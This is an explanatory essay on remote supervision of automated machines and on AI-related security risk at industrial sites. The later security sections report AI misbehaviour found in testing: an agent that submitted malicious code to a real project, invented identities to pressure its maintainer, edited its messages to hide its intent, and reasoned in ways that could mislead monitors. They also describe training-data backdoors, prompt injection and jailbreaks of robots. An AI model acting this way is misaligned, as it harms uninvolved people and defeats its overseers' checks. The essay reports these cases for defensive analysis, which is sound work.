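A remote supervisor's attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. A control room shift can last twelve hours, and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* cites a researcher who saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.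 Alarms work better, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

People also come to trust a machine that is nearly always right. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed experiments and accidents in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of this over-reliance. Relying on the machine is partly reasonable, because if the last 10,000 checks found nothing, the next one probably won't either. Checking everything also adds work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

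Supervision is harder still when the computer is in charge because it makes better decisions than a person. It processes more information, and faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" when human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions in the first place.

A supervisor also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no such time. Distance also removes cues. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) notes that remote drivers struggle to judge speed, acceleration and slopes, and that network delays add to the problem. Better equipment helps with some of this. In trials of remotely driven bulldozers, picture quality affected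 performance most, while simulating the machine's motion brought no extra benefit.

Confusion over modes is a more mundane problem. One remote drill rig uses a video-game controller whose buttons do different things in drilling, set-up and driving modes. In 2014, someone calibrating a driverless truck in Western Australia accidentally switched it to manual mode, and 15 seconds later the truck drove up a roadside bank.

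People who hear many false alarms learn to ignore real ones. Suppose a control room runs two shifts a day and has ten false alarms per shift. If a real danger arises once a month, staff will hear about 600 false alarms for every true one. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it also delays or silences some of the true ones.

Finally, one person may have too many machines. A controller responsible for about 25 trucks called the work "relentless" in an interview quoted in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. Controllers plan routes, answer radios and telephones and write reports as well as watching. If problems arrive at random and take varying lengths of time to solve, a standard formula gives the average wait before the controller can start on a new one:

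wait = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average time a problem takes and *ρ* is the share of the shift the controller is busy. Suppose each truck causes one problem an hour and each problem takes a minute. With 25 trucks the controller is busy 42% of the time, and a new problem waits 43 seconds on average. A truck at 40 km/h covers nearly half a kilometre in that time. With 50 trucks the wait is not twice as long but seven times, at five minutes.

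### The screen at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, an experienced operator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was instructing a trainee, who was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a trailer. Each bulldozer pushed earth along its own strip, then reversed to start again. Behind the strips, a driver in a 120-tonne excavator was scraping loose rock off the pit wall.

The trainee's screen showed four camera views from one selected dozer and, in a small side panel, two views from each of the others. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the trainee was watching one dozer when a second stopped pushing, and switched to the second one to find the fault. The third dozer, about 50 metres from both, therefore appeared only in the side panel as it reversed towards the excavator.

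The other displays couldn't make up for this. The excavator was missing from the map because it had no equipment to report its position to the dozers' control system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its separate tracker. Cameras overlooking the whole area might have shown it, but nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with another system. The excavator driver was facing away from the dozer, behind piled-up dirt, and believed all the dozers had moved to the far end during the lunch break. The earth bank meant to separate the machines had a gap.

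The dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the wall. It then kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times, because it hadn't reached its programmed position. The control system stopped it about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its tracks had slipped for five seconds. Nobody was hurt. The excavator's driver had tried to radio the control room, found the channel busy and changed channels, but got through only after the dozer had stopped. The NSW Resources Regulator noted in its first release on the collision that the driver had no other way to stop the dozer.

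Watching more carefully would not have been a dependable solution, because the trainee's job included fault-finding, which required looking away from the other machines. The mine had increased its fleet of these dozers from one in 2015 to four in 2018 without considering whether the extra machines required extra safeguards. It had considered collision-avoidance equipment for machines with drivers, but decided it wasn't reasonably practicable.

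After the collision, it installed a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres of the excavator. Everyone entering the area now carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. The first change means that preventing a collision no longer depends on the supervisor, and the second lets the people most likely to notice the danger stop the machines.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's supervisor was sitting in it and had no other machine to watch. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

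| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification changes between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
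| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But the program discarded the record of her movement whenever it reclassified her, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

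Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the pause began. After it, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The Volvo's own braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

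That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

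The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one, though how much blame she deserves is a separate question. She missed the system's failure before the crash, which came without an alert, but about 19 minutes earlier she had taken control within three seconds when an alert sounded that the system was disengaging.

Uber later put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on and stopped suppressing braking by its own system.

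### How long a takeover takes

Most experiments on taking over from a machine use driving simulators. A participant reads, watches a video or talks on the phone while the car drives itself, until a signal to take over. The *takeover time* runs from that signal to the first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual studies averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Test drivers in real cars were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds over 1,143 takeovers.

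Understanding the scene seems to take more time than putting down a phone. In one 2016 experiment, younger drivers took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. A phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Older drivers were slower in one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, but not in another.

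These experiments are also evidence that human intervention can work. Drivers with longer warnings control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents, up to a point. The studies in the review recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, this leaves about six seconds after the driver has begun to act. If the warning comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

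Average takeover times overstate what a supervisor can do. Some people take far longer than the mean, and a safe warning has to give them enough time. Participants also know that a takeover is coming. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), for example, gave 37 people warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds and displayed a countdown. This tests how well people respond to a warning, but a supervisor may have to notice a fault that triggers no warning. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on the remote control of vehicles at road works, had 23 rather young participants and left out network delays. It describes its data as a baseline for a best-case scenario.

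### Seconds and metres

The Tempe crash can show what these times mean on the road. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* after a delay of *t* seconds needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. The car was doing about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, and could brake at 9 metres per second squared, so the braking alone took about 21 metres. The woman was about 74 metres away when the car came out of a curve and an attentive driver would normally have been able to notice her.

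| Who brakes | Delay (seconds) | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.1 | 23 |
| Average test driver in a real car | 1.14 | 44 |
| Average across takeover experiments | 2.72 | 75 |
| Remote supervisor | 8 | 179 |

The delays for the automatic system and the remote supervisor are assumptions. The supervisor is given four seconds to notice the right picture, three to understand it and one to act, which is optimistic for someone watching several machines. Even so, she would need more than twice the available distance to stop the machine. The average participant in the experiments would stop about a metre too late, although an attentive driver already watching the road should do better.

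By this calculation, a driver had 2.7 seconds to start braking. The NTSB allows only 1.9 seconds because it subtracts the whole stopping time from the time the car would take to reach the point of impact without slowing down. That is stricter than necessary, since a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. With either figure, it is reasonable to conclude, as the NTSB did, that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

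The machine's speed matters as much as the supervisor's alertness. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, a machine travels only 11 metres in the remote supervisor's eight seconds. This helps explain why the control room in Western Australia could stop the straying drill rig in time after workers called.

### What to leave to the supervisor

A remote supervisor can be wrong even when a slow or stationary machine gives her time to decide. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", overriding the car's decision to stop, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Texas officials had counted at least 19 earlier illegal passes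 by Waymo cars before the company's December recall, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports.

Requiring a person to restart a machine that has stopped itself is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks if the person can approve the restart with one word. A safer rule would require two kinds of evidence. For instance, if the agent answers "No" while the car still detects an extended stop arm, the car could show the agent a closer picture, ask a second question, and stay stopped until the conflict is resolved. Even then, the two checks aren't fully independent if the agent sees the bus only through the car's cameras.

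Supervisors are most useful when they don't have to react quickly. They can close a road to driverless trucks before a repair crew arrives, or lower the speed limit when somebody in the pit reports rain. They can authorise a slow step, such as restarting a conveyor, if they have a good view and no other problems waiting. They can also recover a machine that has stopped because it doesn't know what to do. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes this as the typical handover to a remote operator, with the vehicle probably already stationary. Supervisors are also suited to handling an alarm that leaves several minutes to respond, like the one at the imaginary waterworks, provided they have practised what to do next. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that isn't possible, though a simulator can't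 reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

A remote supervisor can't be relied on to notice a rare fault that sets off no alarm, watch two dozen machines closely at once, or prevent a collision that is seconds away. Naming the supervisor in the safety case as the protection against such events only makes the system look safer. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

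## Does AI add to the information-security risk?

An automatic stop protects people only while its sensors report the truth and its commands arrive unaltered, and an intruder may be able to change both. Whether AI makes this danger worse is several questions at once:

- Can attackers mislead or corrupt the AI that runs the equipment?
- Does AI help attackers break into plants, including plants that use no AI?
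- Can an AI system do damage that nobody asked for?
- Does taking people off the site make attacks easier or more harmful, whatever software runs the machines?

The answers can differ for the same workplace. For example, a mine whose driverless trucks follow fixed rules has no learned model to corrupt, but the trucks still depend on a network.

*Artificial Intelligence and Information Security*, a 2021 conference paper by the Russian scholars Chebotareva, Kazantseva and Vologdina, is mainly about how different countries regulate AI. They describe AI as a tool for both attackers, who can use it to automate attacks and crack passwords, and defenders, who can use it to spot threats in real time. The paper is subtitled "Real and Perceived Threats", but they don't sort threats into those two groups. They also don't discuss withdrawing workers from dangerous sites.

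To show the scale of the problem, they cite the more than 700 million online attacks that security products detected per quarter. That count doesn't measure how much danger anyone is in, because most such attempts never come near equipment that could hurt somebody. Chebotareva and colleagues argue, more usefully, that regulation lags behind technology, partly because lawyers can't assess a technology's threats properly until it has developed further. Plant owners can treat a threat as real before then if they can trace each step from the breach to the injury.

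### From a breach to an injury

A breach can injure somebody only if it changes what the equipment does, or stops it from doing something, while people are within its reach. An intruder can cause this by falsifying data. If the chlorine reading at the imaginary waterworks is made too high, the dosing program cuts the dose and germs survive. The operator may see nothing wrong, because her screen shows the same false reading. An intruder can also alter commands, for example by opening a valve or raising a speed limit. The sensor readings are then still accurate, so an alarm may sound in time.

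Lost communication is the third route. The driverless truck at Christmas Creek reversed into a parked truck after its wireless signal dropped and returned. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could create the same situation by jamming the signal at a time of their choosing.

An independent protection system can interrupt all of these, which makes it an attractive target. In 2017 attackers reached the workstation that engineers used to program the protection system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and loaded the Triton malware, which could rewrite the system's instructions. In June and again in August, a check between the system's processors failed and the system brought the plant to a safe state. Investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown. The equipment had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed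 changes.

Triton would have left the plant without protection against the next dangerous fault, or against a second attack that caused one, but it would not have hurt anyone by itself. The failure rates that a safety integrity level is based on don't cover such an attack, because they describe accidental equipment failures.

The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 used altered commands. Intruders with stolen passwords took over the control systems of three regional companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off roughly 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that operators would have used to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

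More recent attacks have been similar. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and it released water for four hours before anyone closed it. The river had room for the extra water. In December 2025 attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power and the customers did not lose heat.

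In July 2026 a coordinated attack hit water systems in several US states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran, and support has grown for stricter oversight and more money for utilities (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*). Water Online's *SWAN Corner* describes the attacks as a scenario its author had warned of three weeks earlier, in which attackers exploit industrial controllers that anyone can reach from the internet.

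None of these attacks needed AI in the plant. Weak passwords and exposed controllers were enough, so an owner who rejects AI to stay safe from hackers may leave the main weaknesses unfixed.

### What an empty site changes

Withdrawing people from a workplace makes it depend more on its network. Unlike a driver in the cab, a remote driver needs a fast two-way link to steer for the whole shift, and anyone who can send commands over that link can drive the machine.

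Remote control, which moves a person out of danger but keeps them in charge, requires a permanent route for commands into the site. A machine that makes its own decisions may need only occasional instructions, and it can stop by itself if the link fails. But it has more software on board to attack, and nobody may be watching closely enough to notice that it is behaving oddly. An owner who chooses remote control to keep a person in charge therefore has to protect the communication link especially well.

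Removing staff from a site also removes its manual backup. The Ukrainian companies could recover quickly because they had crews who knew how to work the breakers and lived close enough to reach them. The US utilities that switched to manual mode needed people who could run the pumps without the computers. Crews can't quickly drive 1,500 km from Perth, and a mine with nobody trained to drive its trucks may have to leave them where they stop. That delay is acceptable for ore production but would be too long for a city's water supply.

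A single false map or malicious update could also affect a whole fleet at once if the trucks share a control system, whereas a thief who steals the keys to one ordinary truck doesn't endanger the other drivers. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses are an accidental example of this problem, because the same software made the same mistake in many places. An intruder would have a reason to look for such a shared weakness. A fleet owner can limit the damage by sending each update to a few machines first, although this delays urgent fixes for the rest.

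These effects don't depend on machine learning and would arise even with fixed rules written in the 1990s, so it would be wrong to attribute them to AI. But if AI is what allows a company to remove everyone from the site, the company should consider these effects when deciding whether to do so.

### What a learned model adds

Attackers can exploit bugs in a program with fixed rules and in the ordinary software around a learned model. The model itself adds other weaknesses because nobody wrote its rules down.

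Someone can give a model *misleading inputs*, which look normal to a person but lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, a mark on a road sign might make a camera system miss the sign, even though nobody has hacked the car. Engineers can correct each error once they find it, but they can't confirm by inspecting the model that no other misleading inputs exist.

The damage can also happen before the model enters service. If someone slips *corrupted data* into the training set, the model may learn a false pattern, or behave well until a chosen signal appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that signal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Alan Turing Institute, it found that around 250 malicious documents could plant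 a simple hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. Builders of large models had hoped that a huge training set would dilute a few bad documents. The hidden behaviour in the experiment was only to produce gibberish, which is far from making a robot dangerous.

Language models add a security risk because they receive both instructions and information as text and don't reliably keep the two apart. A hostile instruction hidden in a maintenance log or an email can therefore change what the model does, an attack that security engineers call prompt injection. The possible harm depends on which systems the model can affect. Companies typically use language models in business systems and simpler predictive models near the equipment, according to December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. A misled model that only drafts reports is a nuisance, but if it can also send work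 orders or settings to the plant, a hostile instruction in an email could affect the machinery.

The same guidance warns about the data used to train AI models. Companies gather operating data from many sensors in one place, and an intruder who steals it learns how the plant works and where an attack would do the most damage. This risk exists even if the model only predicts when a pump needs oil.

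Tests on vehicles and robots have produced mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-reading systems of cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but the attacks overall succeeded much less often than the earlier laboratory papers suggested. One reason was that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so hiding it for a moment isn't enough.

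Robots that take orders from language models did worse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues got three such systems, including a commercially sold robot dog, to accept harmful tasks in nearly every attempt. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues put written commands on signs in view of models that interpret both images and text. The signs misled a driving model in about 82% of tests, and the attack also worked on a small robotic car.

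These researchers chose the conditions, and the models they attacked are no longer the newest, so the percentages don't predict how often attacks will succeed on the road. The comparison is still informative because a robot that follows written language can obey instructions on a sign, while a car that only recognises signs can misread them. A haul truck on a fixed course doesn't need to follow written language, so its owner can avoid this risk by leaving that ability out.

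### AI in the attacker's hands

Attackers can use AI against a plant that has none. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes one such attack on the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work in a series of break-ins at Mexican government organisations.

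In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and had Claude explore it. Claude identified one server as a gateway between the office and the control systems, and as a valuable target, although the attacker had given it no background on industrial equipment and had shown no earlier interest in it. Claude then tried to log in with long lists of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology.

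Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it benefits when owners worry, but its conclusions are restrained. It found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment and says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks. However, AI cut the development of attack software from days or weeks to hours and provided knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked. Many plants have been partly protected because ordinary criminals wouldn't recognise a control system if they found one, and that protection is disappearing.

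AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks leading AI models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. It also found in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company that released it can't withdraw it, whereas it can block a suspicious customer from its own service.

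Laboratory tasks are easier to finish than an attack on a working plant, where the equipment may be old, unusual or poorly documented. The Monterrey attempt failed at a password prompt, but that should reassure other owners only if their own gateways would also have stopped it.

### AI that attacks unasked

An AI system can also break into computer systems without anyone intending an attack. In July 2026 AISI tested how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. As is common in such tests, the agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

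AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it from doing so. AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged the behaviour, but the agent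 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed.

Hacking tools and an open connection make this situation unusual, but AISI (2026) argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it matters beyond testing, because organisations increasingly leave AI to carry out long tasks without supervision. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) try to establish why the agent behaved as it did.

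Just before the attack, the researchers edited the agent's summary of its own work, which it relied on to continue the task. They then let Mythos 5 carry on in a simulation with no internet connection. In some edits, they wrote that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 edits of this kind, the model continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

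They also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and the model was already in the middle of an attack, when it is hard to change course. Still, a plant owner could not count a written prohibition as a safety barrier on this evidence, because a protection device that failed on 12% of demands wouldn't qualify for even the lowest safety integrity level.

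Mythos 5 often justified its actions by describing the maintainer as part of the simulation, but its reasons didn't support that conclusion. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured continuing the task. This is a problem for supervisors who check on an agent by reading its explanations. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate.

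To see whether other models behave similarly, the researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate the risk, because its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated in 89% of its runs, and it might have acted differently in a real network.

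Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This suggests it had not overlooked many such incidents, but four in 481 million isn't an accident rate, since the models probably had no opportunity to do such harm in most of those transcripts.

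All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and none of it involves an agent controlling a machine. An agent told to restart a pump might treat a safety lock as one more obstacle. This is a guess, but it is plausible enough that nobody should give an agent the means to remove the lock.

### What AI and empty sites do for the defence

AI also helps the people who protect plants. Industrial networks tend to carry the same few messages between the same machines every day, so a model can learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it. This suits the Monterrey case well, since thousands of failed logins at an industrial gateway are unusual. Dragos recommends more monitoring, arguing that owners can't rely on keeping every intruder out.

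False alarms limit how much AI can help detect attacks. On a network with a million events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one event in 10,000 raises 100 false alarms daily. Someone has to check them, and control room staff already have enough other alarms to handle.

Defenders can also use AI to rehearse attacks. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built a tool around Claude that imitates known attackers, and tried it on a model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic reports the laboratory's estimate that the tool reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. AFCEA, an association for defence communications, reports that the attack sequences ran to more than 100 steps. A small utility could not have paid experts to reconstruct every reported attack by hand.

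Attackers can work just as fast, so it isn't clear whether they or defenders gain more. Defenders can practise on their own equipment with full documentation and close a weakness for good, but an attacker needs only one plant that hasn't closed it. Defenders probably have the advantage at large companies with security teams, and attackers at small utilities without them, whether or not the plant uses AI.

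Automation also reduces the number of staff an attacker could deceive, threaten or bribe. If each worker with a password has a 0.5% chance per year of handing it to an attacker, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 39% with 100 workers and 14% with 30. This advantage doesn't depend on the machines being intelligent.

Having fewer people to bribe is less of an advantage if each of them can do more damage. A dishonest truck driver can misuse one truck, while a controller's password may give access to 25. Automation also brings in suppliers who maintain the software remotely, some of whom also have passwords. To find out whether fewer people are worth bribing, an owner should count everyone who can change how the machines behave, including people off site.

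### How often an attack can succeed before the gain is gone

The owner can combine these arguments in a simple sum. Let *g* be the number of deaths a year that automation prevents, *k* the number of people a successful attack would kill, and *a* the number of successful attacks per year that wouldn't have happened without automation. Automation saves lives overall as long as

*g* > *a* × *k*, or *a* < *g*/*k*.

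The invented site with 100 workers reduced its expected deaths from 0.020 to 0.010 a year, so *g* is 0.01. If a successful attack would kill two people, the break-even rate is 0.01/2 = 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. More frequent successful attacks would outweigh the gain.

This is a demanding standard, because if 200 such sites automate, one deadly attack a year among them cancels their entire gain. If the attack could kill 50 people in a nearby town instead of two workers, the limit becomes once in 5,000 years.

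Owners can estimate *a* by breaking an attack into steps. Suppose a capable attacker makes a serious attempt once every five years, one attempt in ten reaches the control system, and one in ten of those also defeats the protection system. The rate of deadly attacks is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years, and automation remains worthwhile. Now suppose engineers program both systems from the same workstation, so that an intruder who controls one defeats the other half the time. The rate rises to 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years, and automation causes more deaths than it prevents. Attackers look for such shared weaknesses, which accidents expose only by chance.

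The calculation is sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. By the rule of three, it would take 600 site-years without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 200 years. Even that record would be a poor guide to next year's rate if attackers had meanwhile acquired better tools. Unlike random equipment failures, attacks might become more frequent when someone publishes a cheaper AI model.

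Shared software makes the evidence weaker still. If 50 sites are each at the break-even rate and attackers hit them one at a time, there will be a deadly attack about every four years, and the other 49 sites can learn from it. If one breach would hit all 50 together, the same average means one disaster in 200 years. The owners could then go a whole career without seeing an attack and learn almost nothing about the risk from that clean record.

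Only attacks that automation makes possible belong in the sum. If the old plant already had controllers open to the internet, its workers were at risk from hackers too, and replacing those controllers during automation could make *a* negative. An owner who automates but leaves the exposed controllers in place has less excuse, because the people who could have worked the valves by hand are gone.

### Keeping an intruder away from the machinery

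Most of the useful defences are older than machine learning. The first step is to separate the office network from the equipment network, so that someone who breaks into the office can't go straight on to the equipment. A gateway with a single password, like the one in Monterrey, is a weak separation. The workstation that programs the protection system also needs to be separate from the ordinary control system, and the physical key should stay in the locked position except during approved changes. Keeping the key locked might have stopped the attack on the Saudi plant, even though that attack took great skill to prepare.

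Where information only has to leave the plant, owners can install a device that physically limits data to flowing one way. An AI model outside can then predict when a pump will need repairs, but even a manipulated model cannot send the pump a command. Remote driving cannot rely on one-way flow because commands have to go in. A mine can still reduce the danger by accepting only a short list of commands and having each machine reject any that would exceed its speed limit or take it out of its zone. The machine must check these limits itself, using rules that nobody can change over the network.

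Local stops, like the devices that workers at Wilpinjong now carry, protect the people who remain. A stop should work even when an intruder controls the network, and no remote command should be able to cancel it. A repair crew needs something stronger, such as a switch on the machine that cuts its power and that each crew member can lock.

Manual operation works as a defence only if people practise it. A waterworks might disconnect its control computers for a day twice a year and run the plant by hand, with extra staff standing by. The exercise costs money and carries a small risk, but it shows whether staff can still operate the plant manually. It also makes it easier for managers to disconnect the computers during an attack, since those who have never run the plant without them will hesitate.

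AI agents need limits that don't depend on their good behaviour. AISI drew this lesson from its own incident and now plans to control internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an action as it happens. In a plant, the simplest such limit is to give an agent no account that can change safety equipment. The human maintainer did well to reject the malicious code, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone's vigilance.

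Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to give high-risk AI systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. Suppliers must take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to corrupt training data or ready-made model components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but it sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed.

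The postponement of Article 14 also affects Article 15, and neither will apply directly to machinery. The Machinery Regulation partly fills that gap by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation, whether or not the machine uses AI. Including machines without AI is sensible, since the attackers in Saudi Arabia and Ukraine had little need for AI. However, the rule covers only new machines, so it does not protect old controllers that are still open to the internet.

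## Is anyone morally responsible when no person was in control?

If an intruder kills someone by falsifying a sensor reading, the intruder is to blame. Blame is harder to assign when a machine makes a fatal choice by itself, and some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is to blame. They mean that it would be unfair to blame anyone, though a court might still hold someone liable.

### Matthias's argument

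Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
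3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator can't predict this either, and often can't supervise the machine because it is too fast or has better information.
5. Some of the harm such machines do is therefore harm that nobody controlled well enough to be fairly blamed for.
6. Society won't give these machines up, since simpler ones can't do the same work. The gap will remain until people find another way to assign responsibility.

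One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best, but Matthias argues that this statistic does not rule out a particular error.

The third step is the weakest. Many learned models stop learning before they enter service, so engineers can at least test the version that will run. People can also be at fault with less foresight than Matthias requires. A manufacturer can't predict which of its valves will stick, but if it knows that one in ten will and sells them to a chlorine plant anyway, it deserves blame for any leak they cause.

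Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, his version depends on the machine being only partly like a person. The machine is independent enough to break the link between the designers' work and the result, but it lacks the inner life that would make it a sensible target for blame. A commander who deploys it influences its general behavior but doesn't choose the target. The manager of a mine whose trucks plan their own routes would be in a similar position, because she decides that the trucks will run but not where each one turns.

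### Knowing the risk

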